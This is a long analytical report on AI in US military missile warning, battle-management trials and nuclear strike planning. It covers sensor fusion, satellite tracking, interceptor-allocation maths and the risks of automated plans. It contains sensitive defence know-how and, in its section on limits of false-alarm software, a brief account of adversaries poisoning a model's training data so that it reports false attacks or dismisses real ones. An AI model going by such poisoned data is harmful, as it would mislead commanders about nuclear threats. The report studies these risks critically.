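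The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that takes in live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would combine them into one continuously updated picture, separate objects that fly close together and attribute events to particular actors or weapons. New data must reach the display within 5 seconds of arriving, and ideally within 2. The normal load would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but the system would also have to handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times as much.

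The outputs must include confidence scores, a record of the data behind them and transparent reasoning. Some would be displayed to operators, while others would go directly to automated command-and-control systems. DIU wants alerts that can support an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who supervises, or a fully automated process.

Cutting the time limit from 5 seconds to 2 helps a missile defence crew trying to hit a fast-moving weapon, but makes almost no difference to a president's decision about a missile with a 30-minute flight. The software is also meant to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", which would be hard for people to check. An analyst who could not have found a pattern probably cannot confirm it by looking at the same data, and has to rely on the software's explanation of how it found the pattern.

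A subtler risk of mixing intelligence reports with sensor data is that officers may count the same evidence twice. If a report of Russian launch preparations leads the software to assign a higher probability that a faint track is a missile, officers who have read the report may then treat the track as new evidence that the report was right. The provenance record could reveal this, but only if someone has time to read it.

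Agahi cites the project in a discussion of nuclear early warning, and the project's output could plausibly reach nuclear commanders through shared intelligence channels. But the solicitation shows only what the Pentagon wants to buy, not whether such a system works.

### New satellites in low orbit

The Pentagon is also changing its sensors, because better software cannot recover a signal that no sensor recorded. The Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, from a series that began in 1970 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 1 October 2026). SBIRS remains in high orbits, and a successor will join it there. The larger change is in low orbit, where the Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, plans at least 300 to 500 satellites to track missiles and relay data. *Missile Warning Satellites*, a GAO audit published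 in January 2026, puts planned spending at nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029.

Satellites in low orbit are closer to their targets, which should help them follow dim, manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. But each one has a given place in view for only about ten minutes and moves so fast that the background in its images keeps changing. Covering the Earth takes about 72 satellites in low orbit, compared with four in geosynchronous orbit. Each tracking satellite will process its own images into a two-dimensional track of the object's position, movement across the image and brightness. Software on the ground will then combine tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional path. A status sheet from the Space Development Agency (2026) also lists fusion in orbit and fusion of data from different kinds of sensor.

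GAO found that much of this chain did not yet work. The demonstration satellites could detect launches only if an operator set the time of observation. They recorded for ten minutes, and the data took days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without onboard image-processing software, and the first of them received it only in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. SDA and its contractors had not yet shown that they could produce, either in orbit or on the ground, the timely and accurate tracks needed against hypersonic weapons.

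Defense officials told GAO auditors that finding targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the tracking system. SDA answered that its contractors had demonstrated clutter suppression several times, against a range of targets. GAO does not say whether the algorithms use machine learning, but they perform the step where developers would be most tempted to use it.

SDA began launching its first operational generation in September 2025, before it had finished testing the ground system. It does not expect full capability until the third generation, whose launches start in 2029. Officials at the three military commands that GAO interviewed, including STRATCOM, said they had little insight into how SDA set its requirements. GAO made six recommendations, including proper assessments of whether new technology is ready and a single schedule for the whole network. The department accepted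 five and partly accepted the sixth. SDA has kept buying satellites, reporting contracts for 72 more tracking satellites in December 2025. The U.S. Space Force has also announced awards for 36 satellites intended for missile defence.

### Limits on the promise of fewer false alarms

The false-track software has one great advantage over other warning applications of AI: its main job is to recognise false tracks, and it has an enormous number of examples of them. Real missiles are much scarcer. At the rate Sodders gives, five or six real events a month, ten years of records would hold about 650, none of them from a large nuclear attack. A model can learn to recognise clutter very well and still have little basis for judging hundreds of simultaneous launches. The wider system that DIU wants would face a harder version of this problem because it would also have to predict an opponent's behaviour.

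Even good training data go out of date. Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers would have to add new weapons to the training examples as countries introduced them, which leaves a gap between a weapon's first appearance and the next version of the model. He also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so each new generation of satellites changes the data the software has to sort. A model trained on SBIRS data, which come mostly from satellites that hardly move relative to the ground, may do badly on images from low orbit. A nuclear war would also create conditions that no archive contains, because explosions would disturb the atmosphere while sensors and links failed. Rule-based programs would be less reliable in those conditions too, but their engineers can state when each rule holds, whereas a learned model may return an answer with high confidence in conditions its developers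 never considered.

An opponent may also cause errors deliberately, by feeding misleading signals to the sensors or by corrupting a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. In a hypothetical crisis that Hays uses to test the command system, attempts at data poisoning come months before any missile warning. Such interference could make the software report a false attack or, if the software is a filter, dismiss a real missile as clutter. An outsider would find it hard to alter the military's own archive of satellite tracks, but would have more opportunities with software that draws on many outside sources and retrains while in service. Independent sensors are a good defence against misleading signals because the opponent has to fool all of them consistently.

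Confidence scores can mislead even when no opponent is trying to deceive the model. A model is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the tracks it scores at 90 per cent are real. If developers train a model on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it is well calibrated for that mix, a score of 90 per cent means the odds that a track is real are 9 to 1. In daily operations, where false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1, the odds for the same track are 9 to 1,200, or less than 1 per cent. Engineers can correct for this when they know the true mix, but nobody knows the chance of an attack during a crisis, as was the case in the false warnings of 1979 to 1983. DIU requires confidence scores but sets no standard for their accuracy.

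### Certification and the two-sensor rule

The public wording of the two-sensor rule, which Hays quotes from a Pentagon handbook, requires the two sources to be "associated with the same event", so the rule depends on matching their data correctly. A program that wrongly matched a satellite's track of a harmless space launch with a radar's track of falling debris could report them as one event confirmed by two kinds of sensor. Both sensors would be working properly, and the rule would appear to be satisfied. This is a practical concern for FORGE, whose managers told Sodders that they intend to correlate SBIRS detections with radar data inside the same system.

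A sensor also needs certification before it can feed the official system for assessing attacks. In Breaking Defense's *Space Development Agency missile tracking data will inform NC3* (2022), Derek Tournear, then SDA's director, describes the two main requirements. The sensor must have an acceptable rate of false alarms and be able to keep providing warning during a nuclear attack. Tournear was confident about the first because several satellites, in both low and medium orbits, should detect each launch.

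His argument is sound for faults in a single satellite, and probably for reflected sunlight, which depends on the angle of view. It is weaker for errors that the satellites share. They all use infrared, so adding more of them does not add a second physical method of detection. GAO also found that several contractors use the same supplier for their infrared sensors and clutter-suppression algorithms. GAO counted this as an advantage because lessons from the demonstration satellites carry over to later ones. But a flaw in a shared algorithm could make dozens of satellites report the same false missile.

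The requirement to survive an attack has been harder to meet. SBIRS satellites are shielded against the effects of nuclear explosions. The Space Force officer in charge of buying the new satellites acknowledged that the service had so far put tracking ahead of such protection, partly because of cost (Albon 2024, *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*). Tournear answered that the network could lose satellites and keep working. That holds if an enemy destroys them one at a time, but one nuclear explosion in low orbit could damage a great many at once. Hays notes that Russia may be preparing to put a nuclear weapon there.

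In 2022, Tournear could not say when certification would come, but he thought there was plenty of time because SBIRS and its certified successor would stay in orbit for decades. Until then, fusion software may combine certified and uncertified data in one track, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight such a track would carry. Machine learning also makes certification harder. Testers certify a particular version of the software, but DIU wants a system that updates its models of weapons in real time, so it would soon differ from the version they tested.

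Most of these sensors serve conventional forces too. The Defense Support Program was built to warn of a Soviet attack, but its satellites also detected Iraqi missiles in 1991. The new tracking satellites will support regional missile defence as well as national warning. In a conventional war, an opponent would therefore have a good reason to blind them, and American officers might take that as preparation for a nuclear strike. Sharing also affects how engineers set the software's alarm threshold. An air-defence crew can tolerate some false alarms, because each one wastes at most a few interceptors, while a missed missile may kill the crew. A threshold that suits them could be much too low for a system whose warnings may reach the president. If both users rely on the same fused track, a software update made for one changes what the other receives.

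### Simulation, staged testing and a separate channel

Developers can make up for some of the missing attack data with simulation. DIU favours companies that can generate synthetic data and check their models against representative test cases. A simulator can run an attack with hundreds of missiles, jammed radars and failed satellites thousands of times. This is a good way to find failures but a weaker way to rule them out, because a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include, and a model trained and tested on the same simulator may learn patterns that exist only there. The false alarm of November 1979 also showed why simulated attacks should run on computers with no connection to the live displays.

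Testing new software in stages limits the damage from problems that simulation misses. The software can run first on archived tracks, then alongside the operators without affecting their screens, then as advice, and finally as a filter. The false-track project has completed the first stage. Sodders writes that the Space Force can add it without disrupting the existing processing algorithms, which should make a parallel trial fairly easy. The trial would be slow, since a year would yield only about 65 real events. GAO's audit shows how easily schedule pressure can displace this kind of testing. SDA replaced the main demonstration planned for its first satellites with a series of smaller ones, and carried the untested work over into satellites meant for operational use.

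The strongest safeguard is an independent channel that uses no AI. The Space Force could keep one infrared path and one radar path running on fixed rules and separate computers, and show their results next to the fused picture. A learned model then could not produce a two-sensor confirmation by itself, and a flaw in it would show up as a disagreement between the displays. The older channel would cost money to run and would take up operators' attention with false tracks that the new software removes.

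Crews would also need a rule for when the learned system and the older channel disagree. A cautious rule could treat a report from the learned system alone as a reason to investigate further, but never count it toward the two required sensors. Operators would also check any track that the older channel kept and the model rejected. STRATCOM and the Space Force would have to agree on the rule in advance, because a crew has no time to work out which display to believe when a missile may be 15 minutes away.

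## Air Force trials of AI battle management

After warning software estimates what is coming, someone has to decide how to use the available aircraft, interceptors and radars. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has been testing whether AI can speed up that decision. In its Las Vegas experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), programmers spend about two weeks writing software. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then use it in a simulated war.

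None of the published trial scenarios involved nuclear weapons, and Hays notes that the parent programme, the Advanced Battle Management System, is not formally part of nuclear operations. The trials are still the best public evidence on whether software can produce sound plans in the few minutes that an attack might allow.

### Three trials in 2025

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each 2025 trial focused on one. The first, in April, was about deciding which actions toward a given object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permitted and desirable. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that US and Canadian crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second,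 some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The second trial, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for each target. The scenario was an attack on enemy air power, but the crews could also use Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on watching the event, explains that this work is slow because one task may need weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

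In September, the software had to produce a whole course of action, which is a candidate plan for a commander to consider. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools weighed risk, fuel, timing and routes. Canadian and British operators took part alongside Americans.

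| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which actions to consider | Which weapon for which target | A full course of action |
| Software teams | 4 from industry, 1 Air Force | 6 from industry, 1 Air Force | 6 from industry, 1 Air Force |
| Speed | Average decision time cut to a seventh | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes |
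| Number of options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | More than people; no ratio published |
| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

Officials have given very different figures for the speed gain in July. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. The software was therefore 120 times faster for the set, or 400 times faster per option, which is the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. These figures exclude the time a person needed to check the recommendations. If checking one option took two minutes,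 checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews spent writing three of their own.

More output makes checking even harder. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, too many for a crew to read during a fight. The tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent, so whoever wrote the ranking rule largely determined which options the battle manager considered.

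### Fast plans that did not work

Claude acknowledged that some of the July plans were not viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer would notice at once if software sent a tank on an air mission, but has to know the weapon well to catch this kind of error. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to account for such factors. Some faults are easy to fix once found. In one company's case, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

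The 97 per cent result in September does little to show whether the tools could avoid the mistake with the infrared weapon, because limits in the simulation kept the organisers from fully building weather into the trial. Staff instead announced its effects themselves, for example by telling the crews that an airfield had closed.

The comparison with people was also uneven. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, the number of plans it judged or its criteria. Ohlund listed caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and replaced the classified data they normally use with unclassified approximations. One participant had two years' training and no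 experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, with spreadsheets of the odds that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. People forgot parts of it under pressure, while the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

A real attack would also confront people with unfamiliar problems under stress, so the human score of 48 per cent has some relevance. The machine's score is harder to apply to a real attack, because nobody would have time to tidy the data. Even if the tool is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a list of ten plans has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of including at least one that is unworkable.

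*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an Army War College wargame on 18 July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a military system running the language model GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realise it. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o. The incident is still a useful warning about speed, because the team saved time writing the plan but then spent half an hour following a flawed one.

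### Linked tools and the route to nuclear command

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in one workflow. The first identified objects of interest, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now complete five or six in that time. His estimate is more informative than the eight-second figure because it includes the crew's own work, though the crew had also had a week's practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when it announced the trial.

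Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. An officer who sees only the final plan may not be able to tell that the first tool misidentified an object.

Another trial followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or quality but says that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Officials plan to move successful tools to classified networks for use in combat. In early 2026, Ohlund had said that none of the six companies' tools from the September trial was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

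The tools in these trials could reach nuclear command through the Pentagon's wider project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that integrating NC3 is one of the five lines of effort in the project's strategy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara says that the modernisation of NC3 can benefit from this work. Neither source shows that a DASH tool has been added to a nuclear system. Faster planning would be attractive there, though, because a plan that takes people 19 minutes to write would use up most of the warning time for a missile with a 30-minute flight.

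In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that people "in the loop" help create the options, while people "on the loop" receive options that a computer has already prioritised and sequenced, and make some final decisions. Under the more common definition, a human is in the loop whenever a specified action requires a person's decision. A commander could meet that definition by approving the first item on a list that software had written and ranked.

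### Dividing interceptors among missiles

Behind many battle-management tools is an allocation problem, which is how to divide limited weapons among competing tasks. Suppose two missiles are approaching, one threatening a place valued at 10 and the other a place valued at 6. The defender has three interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the missile it is fired at. If a missile that gets through destroys its target, and the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the expected losses are:

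| Interceptors against first missile | Interceptors against second missile | Expected loss, values 10 and 6 | Expected loss, values 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | **2.25** |
| 2 | 1 | **5.5** | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 5.25 |

The first missile has a 25 per cent chance of getting past two interceptors, which gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The second missile faces one interceptor and adds 6 × 0.5 = 3, for a total of 5.5. This is the best plan when the two places are worth 10 and 6. If the second place is worth less than 2.5, the defender does better to leave it undefended and fire all three interceptors at the first missile.

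Somebody would have to enter these values before a nuclear attack began, because no sensor can measure them. They would express how much a city matters relative to a missile field, or a command post relative to an air base. An officer who approves the software's plan in a few seconds is also accepting those earlier judgements. Hays rates AI-assisted force allocation as a medium risk, partly because it could set the wrong priorities when the situation is ambiguous.

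For any number of missiles and interceptors, the task is to find the assignment that minimises:

Expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the value of the place that missile i threatens, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor j destroys missile i. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the defender assigns interceptor j to missile i and 0 if not. The product (Π) is the chance that missile i survives every interceptor sent against it, and the sum (Σ) adds up the expected losses from all the missiles. The defender can assign each interceptor to only one missile.

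When the interceptors are identical, the defender can assign them one at a time, each to the missile where it reduces the expected loss most. This method can fail badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose two missiles each threaten a place worth 10. Interceptor A has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the first missile and an 80 per cent chance of stopping the second. Interceptor B has an 80 per cent chance against the first and cannot reach the second. The method assigns A to the first missile, where it reduces the expected loss most, so B can only be fired at the same missile. The expected loss is 10.2. Assigning A to the second missile and B to the first would reduce it to 4.

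The value of each assignment depends on the others, so a planner cannot choose them separately, and the number of combinations grows very fast. With 20 different interceptors and 10 missiles, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign every interceptor. A computer checking a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Specialised algorithms rule out most combinations without checking them and often find the best plan, or one close to it. But the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. A tool with only seconds to run may therefore have to return a good plan without proof that it is the best.

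Even a perfect solution would be only as good as the probabilities it uses. If the interceptors' chance of success were 20 per cent instead of 50, firing all three at the first missile would be slightly better than splitting them two and one, even with values of 10 and 6. Independence between interceptors matters as much here as it does for sensors. If a shared software fault meant that all three either worked or failed, with a 50 per cent chance of each, the two-and-one plan would have an expected loss of 8, not 5.5, because a second interceptor against the same missile would add no protection.

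### Responding to an opponent's moves

Allocation becomes harder when the opponent keeps moving. Counter-manoeuvring covers three different jobs: tracking weapons that change course, moving aircraft and command posts out of danger, and rerouting communications.

A weapon that turns in flight can change the values in the formula. If the second missile in the example turned from the place worth 6 towards the one worth 1, the best plan would change from firing two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second to firing all three at the first. The software has to detect the turn, estimate the new target and reassign the interceptors before it is too late to fire. Speed helps because a defender with enough time could fire one interceptor at each missile, see which survived and then use the third. With the original values, this would reduce the expected loss from 5.5 to 4.75. Some proposals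 would have AI track such weapons within NC3, and Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has tried algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter.

The DASH trials covered the second job directly, since the September problems included finding new bases for aircraft. Nuclear forces have long moved in response to warnings, as some did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. There appears to be no public proposal for AI to decide when US nuclear bombers or command posts should disperse. The closest is Hays's suggestion that AI could help commanders work out which forces and communications had survived a first strike.

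Officials have gone furthest towards using AI in NC3 for the third job, rerouting communications. TWZ reported that Major General Neuman proposed having AI choose the path for a president's order. Hays also supports tools that would detect jamming or a cyberattack and route messages around it. According to an award summary published by Inknowvation, the Air Force gave MTI Systems a contract of about $1.5 million to adapt its network controller, FlowAgility, to NC3 links. The software would use models of radio physics, weather and movement to predict which links were about to fail, then use machine learning to draw up a plan for the network. It would also connect to the communications hardware so that it could carry out the plan itself.

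Finding the most reliable path through a network is much easier than allocating interceptors. If links fail independently, the chance that a path works is the product of the chances that its links work. A path of two links, each 90 per cent reliable, works 81 per cent of the time, while a path of three links, each 95 per cent reliable, works about 86 per cent of the time. Standard algorithms find the best path exactly, even in large networks, so the hard part is estimating how reliable each link is while an enemy is attacking it.

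For a short launch order, however, it may be better to use both paths than to choose one. Sending the order over both raises to about 97 per cent the chance that at least one copy arrives, and the United States already sends such orders by several means at once. Choosing the best path would help more with traffic that is too bulky to duplicate freely, such as sensor data and the president's conferences. According to the FlowAgility summary, the software could organise traffic into redundant paths as well as reduce delay.

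Rerouting also carries a political risk. To avoid a slow route, software might bypass a command post where a senior adviser joins the discussion. Hays warns that automatic changes to communications could accidentally bypass key decision-makers, in effect passing some of their authority to others. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring the software to keep certain connections open or alert an operator if it could not. They would have to list those connections beforehand, including those to the people who would take over if the usual officials were dead or out of reach.

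### Dispersal that looks like preparation for attack

A government has good reason to scatter its bombers and get its command posts into the air if it fears a nuclear strike, or if it is about to launch one and expects retaliation. Satellites would detect much the same movements in either case, so the other side's software would have to estimate which explanation was more likely.

In a hypothetical example, a country disperses its bombers before 90 per cent of the attacks it plans, and in 30 per cent of crises in which it only fears being attacked. Seeing the bombers disperse should then triple the odds of an attack, raising a 10 per cent chance to 25 per cent. If the software also detects refuelling aircraft taking off and a command post leaving its base, and counts each of the three movements as separate evidence that triples the odds, it will report a 75 per cent chance. But if all three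 movements always follow from the same order to disperse, the correct answer is still 25 per cent.

Planning tools could make this mistake more likely. A country with software that recommends dispersal within seconds may disperse more often and move more of its forces at once. If it began dispersing in 80 per cent of the crises in which it was merely afraid, dispersal would be very weak evidence of an attack, raising the probability only from 10 to about 11 per cent. A rival's model trained on the country's earlier behaviour would still give 25 per cent, or 75 if it counted the movements separately. The rival might then disperse its own forces, which the first country's software could interpret in the same way.

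Hays warns that opaque systems on opposing sides could create unintended feedback loops of this kind, adding to uncertainty and leaving less time to react. There is no public record of rival military AI systems triggering reactions in each other, and people can misread a dispersal without software. A well-designed model might do better than a frightened analyst, because it could compare the movements with years of exercises and show how often similar movements had been harmless. It would need to treat linked movements as one piece of evidence, and its developers would need to update it when the other side changed its habits.

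The allocation formula can also mislead the side that disperses, because it assumes that an attack will happen. Before an attack, the expected loss also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the chance of attack is 1 per cent, and that dispersal would cut the damage from 100 to 40. If the chance stays the same, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.4. If dispersal alarms the opponent and the chance rises above 2.5 per cent, the expected loss rises above 1. A tool that treats the chance of attack as fixed will recommend dispersal whenever it reduces the damage.

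Ohlund said that the July 2026 trial had focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions by opponents who respond to each other, and that future trials would continue this work. The published DASH results report the speed, number and tactical validity of plans. A dispersal plan could do well on all three measures and still frighten the other side into striking first. Future trials could measure how often an opposing team mistakes a protective move for an attack.

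## Computer planning of nuclear strikes

In the Air Force trials, software wrote conventional battle plans in under a minute. Nuclear strike plans have traditionally taken far longer. In the late 1980s, revising the American war plan generally took 18 months and giving weapons new targets took eight hours, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of a large Pentagon AI programme. The Pentagon has been trying to shorten both times ever since.

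### From a fixed plan to adaptive planning

Until 1960 the Air Force and the Navy planned separately for nuclear war, and the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines made the lack of coordination worse. Kent, an Air Force analyst, recalls in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* that he advised a general to stop trying to put the submarines under the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and to propose a joint planning staff instead. SAC's commander would lead it from Omaha, with a Navy admiral as his deputy. The government set up a staff along those lines, and the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, took effect in 1961.

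The SIOP specified in advance which forces would strike which targets and when, so a short message could put it into effect. The plan was slow to change, and early versions gave a president few options besides an enormous attack. From the 1970s, presidents directed planners to add smaller options, but the military still controlled most of the details. President Ronald Reagan took part in a simulated missile attack conference in November 1981. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* notes that civilian and presidential authority over nuclear planning had eroded over time.

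USSTRATCOM (1994), a statement of requirements that the Pentagon has released with many passages blacked out, describes the computers in detail. The planning system dated from the 1960s, ran on an IBM mainframe and contained about 20 million lines of code. Roughly 140 planners and analysts used it to choose targets, assign weapons, plan the missile and aircraft missions and analyse the result. They had to finish most of each step before starting the next. People made the trade-offs, using the computers to store the data and do the calculations.

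STRATCOM wanted to replace this cycle with what it called the "Living SIOP". Planners would enter routine changes continually, revise the plan when US forces changed substantially, and go through the full process only when political guidance changed. It also asked for better adaptive planning, so that leaders could get options for unforeseen threats.

The target times for adaptive planning are still secret, but according to the document, they covered the period from the arrival of national guidance to the completion of a plan. They left out the time needed to approve the plan, send it to the forces and prepare the units, along with any changes to databases or software that had to come first. A claim that AI could produce a strike option in minutes may leave out the same steps.

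The United States dropped the SIOP name in 2003, but STRATCOM still wanted faster planning. In 2024, General Cotton wanted options in a couple of minutes, which is close to the goal a Pentagon research project set in 1988.

### The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment began in 1988. By March 1990 it was part of Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to build intelligent machines. Roland reports that the experiment aimed to cut the time for revising the SIOP to three days and for retargeting to three minutes. Commanders could then have changed targets during an enemy attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Storm Flags on the Budget Front*, SAC's commander, General John Chain, similarly asked for new airborne command posts with room for larger staffs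 and for computers to help with "adaptive planning" during a nuclear war.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a more specific purpose for computer planning, which was to target the Soviet Union's mobile missile launchers. Expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, would turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers. The software would not control any weapons.

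These two accounts are compatible, but they have opposite implications for stability. Being able to rewrite its plans during an attack makes a country's second-strike capability more secure, while being able to find and destroy a rival's mobile missiles threatens the rival's. The rival cannot easily tell which use the country intends. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking mobile launchers can be destabilising if others merely believe it works, and that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does.

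There appears to be no public account of whether the experiment met its goals. Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993, and Roland concludes that the programme as a whole produced some useful components but that its managers failed to connect them into a system. One of its other planning tools, the Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool, was a clear success. It cut the time needed to plan a large military move from days or weeks to hours, and in 1990 the US military used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Logistics planners can improve the software by comparing a plan with what actually arrives, a test that has no equivalent in nuclear planning.

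### The planning cycle and the proposals for AI

The 2025 primer by Saltini and colleagues is a fairly full public account of what AI might do in nuclear planning today. It uses the term "adaptive targeting" for updating and re-ranking targets as intelligence or conditions change. The table matches its proposals to the steps of the planning cycle.

| Step | What people do | What AI might do | Basis in the primer |
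|---|---|---|---|
| Political guidance | Leaders set goals and limits | No role proposed; software takes the commander's objectives as given | None needed |
| Intelligence | Analysts maintain databases of possible targets | Merge images, reports and older records, and flag changes | Conventional practice; nuclear use is the authors' inference |
| Options | Planners match forces to goals | Continually generate, compare and re-rank strike options | Authors' inference from official wording |
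| Feasibility and consequences | Planners check limits and estimate results | Forecast outcomes and suggest courses of action | Authors say modernisation efforts are exploring this |
| Human approval | Officers check plans; the president decides | Recommend changes and prepare technical solutions for officers to review | Authors' expectation |
| Reassessment after losses | Analysts judge what has survived | Assess damage faster and update the plan | Authors' view of AI's potential |

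The paper acknowledges its guesswork, saying that it "inferred" the main functions of the subsystems and "connected the dots" from open sources.

Saltini and colleagues' inference about strike options is their weakest. The official list of NC3 functions includes "adaptive nuclear planning", which they take as a move towards AI tools that generate and re-rank strike options in real time. But General Chain was already using the term in the 1980s, and USSTRATCOM used it in 1994 for work that people did with ordinary software. The phrase shows that the Pentagon wants flexible plans, but not whether it will use AI to make them.

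Sylvia Mishra, who co-wrote the primer, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) that AI was already widespread in NC3, but her examples were all about detecting threats and building a picture of events. She described only what AI could do for adaptive targeting, so on the public evidence that use remains a proposal. She also warned that the United States, China and Russia have no agreed standards for testing the algorithms they put into such systems.

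The proposals also don't solve the problem of options changing while people are reviewing or approving them. Saltini and colleagues describe a system that automatically adjusts its list of priorities as new data arrive, and they want officers to review changes before anyone carries them out. If the list changes while an officer is reading it, the officer may approve something different from what they checked. Similarly, a president could choose an option that the software revises a minute later. Designers could prevent this by freezing each option when it is submitted for approval and treating any later change as a new option. The frozen version would gradually go out of date, so the president would also need to know how old it was.

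### Assessing damage after an attack

After an attack, planners would need to know which of their own forces had survived and, if they had retaliated, what damage their strikes had done. According to Saltini and colleagues, software already reports the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone polling each unit. They suggest that AI could help assess strike damage by comparing satellite and aircraft images with other sensor readings, then passing the results to analysts and back into the plan. The study they cite in this passage is about AI in Ukraine, where the war is conventional and satellites and communications have largely kept working. A nuclear war could destroy many of the sensors and links that damage assessment depends on, and smoke and dust could hide the ground.

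Missing reports could seriously distort estimates of the surviving force. Suppose that 50 of 100 units survive an attack, but communications failures prevent 30 of the survivors from reporting. Commanders would hear from only 20 units, but each of the 80 silent units would still have a 30 in 80 chance, or about 38 per cent, of having survived. Software that counted silent units as destroyed would put the surviving force at 20 instead of 50. That mistake could push a president to use the remaining weapons quickly for fear of losing them too.

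The software may also misjudge the enemy's losses. If it wrongly reports that a strike failed, it may recommend another, which would kill more people and look like escalation. If it wrongly reports success, the president may stop before achieving the stated goal. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, as with the threshold for a missile alarm, so somebody has to decide which is worse. Cotton's 2025 promise of a human in the loop, which Hays quotes, applies to decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it. The promise should therefore cover damage assessment, which would inform the decision to stop.

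### What optimisation can settle

Optimisation means searching for the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. The formula for dividing interceptors among missiles was one example. Computers are very good at this kind of search. They can also show that a plan is impossible, perhaps because it needs more aircraft than exist or breaks a limit that leaders have set.

They can also reject some plans without anyone having to make a moral judgement. In the invented example below, the first score, out of 100, is how fully each plan meets a military goal. The last two columns subtract points for civilian deaths.

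| Plan | Military goal met | Expected civilian deaths | Score at 1 point per 100,000 deaths | Score at 5 points per 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1,000,000 | **80** | 40 |
| B | 70 | 100,000 | 69 | **65** |
| C | 60 | 200,000 | 58 | 50 |
| No strike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

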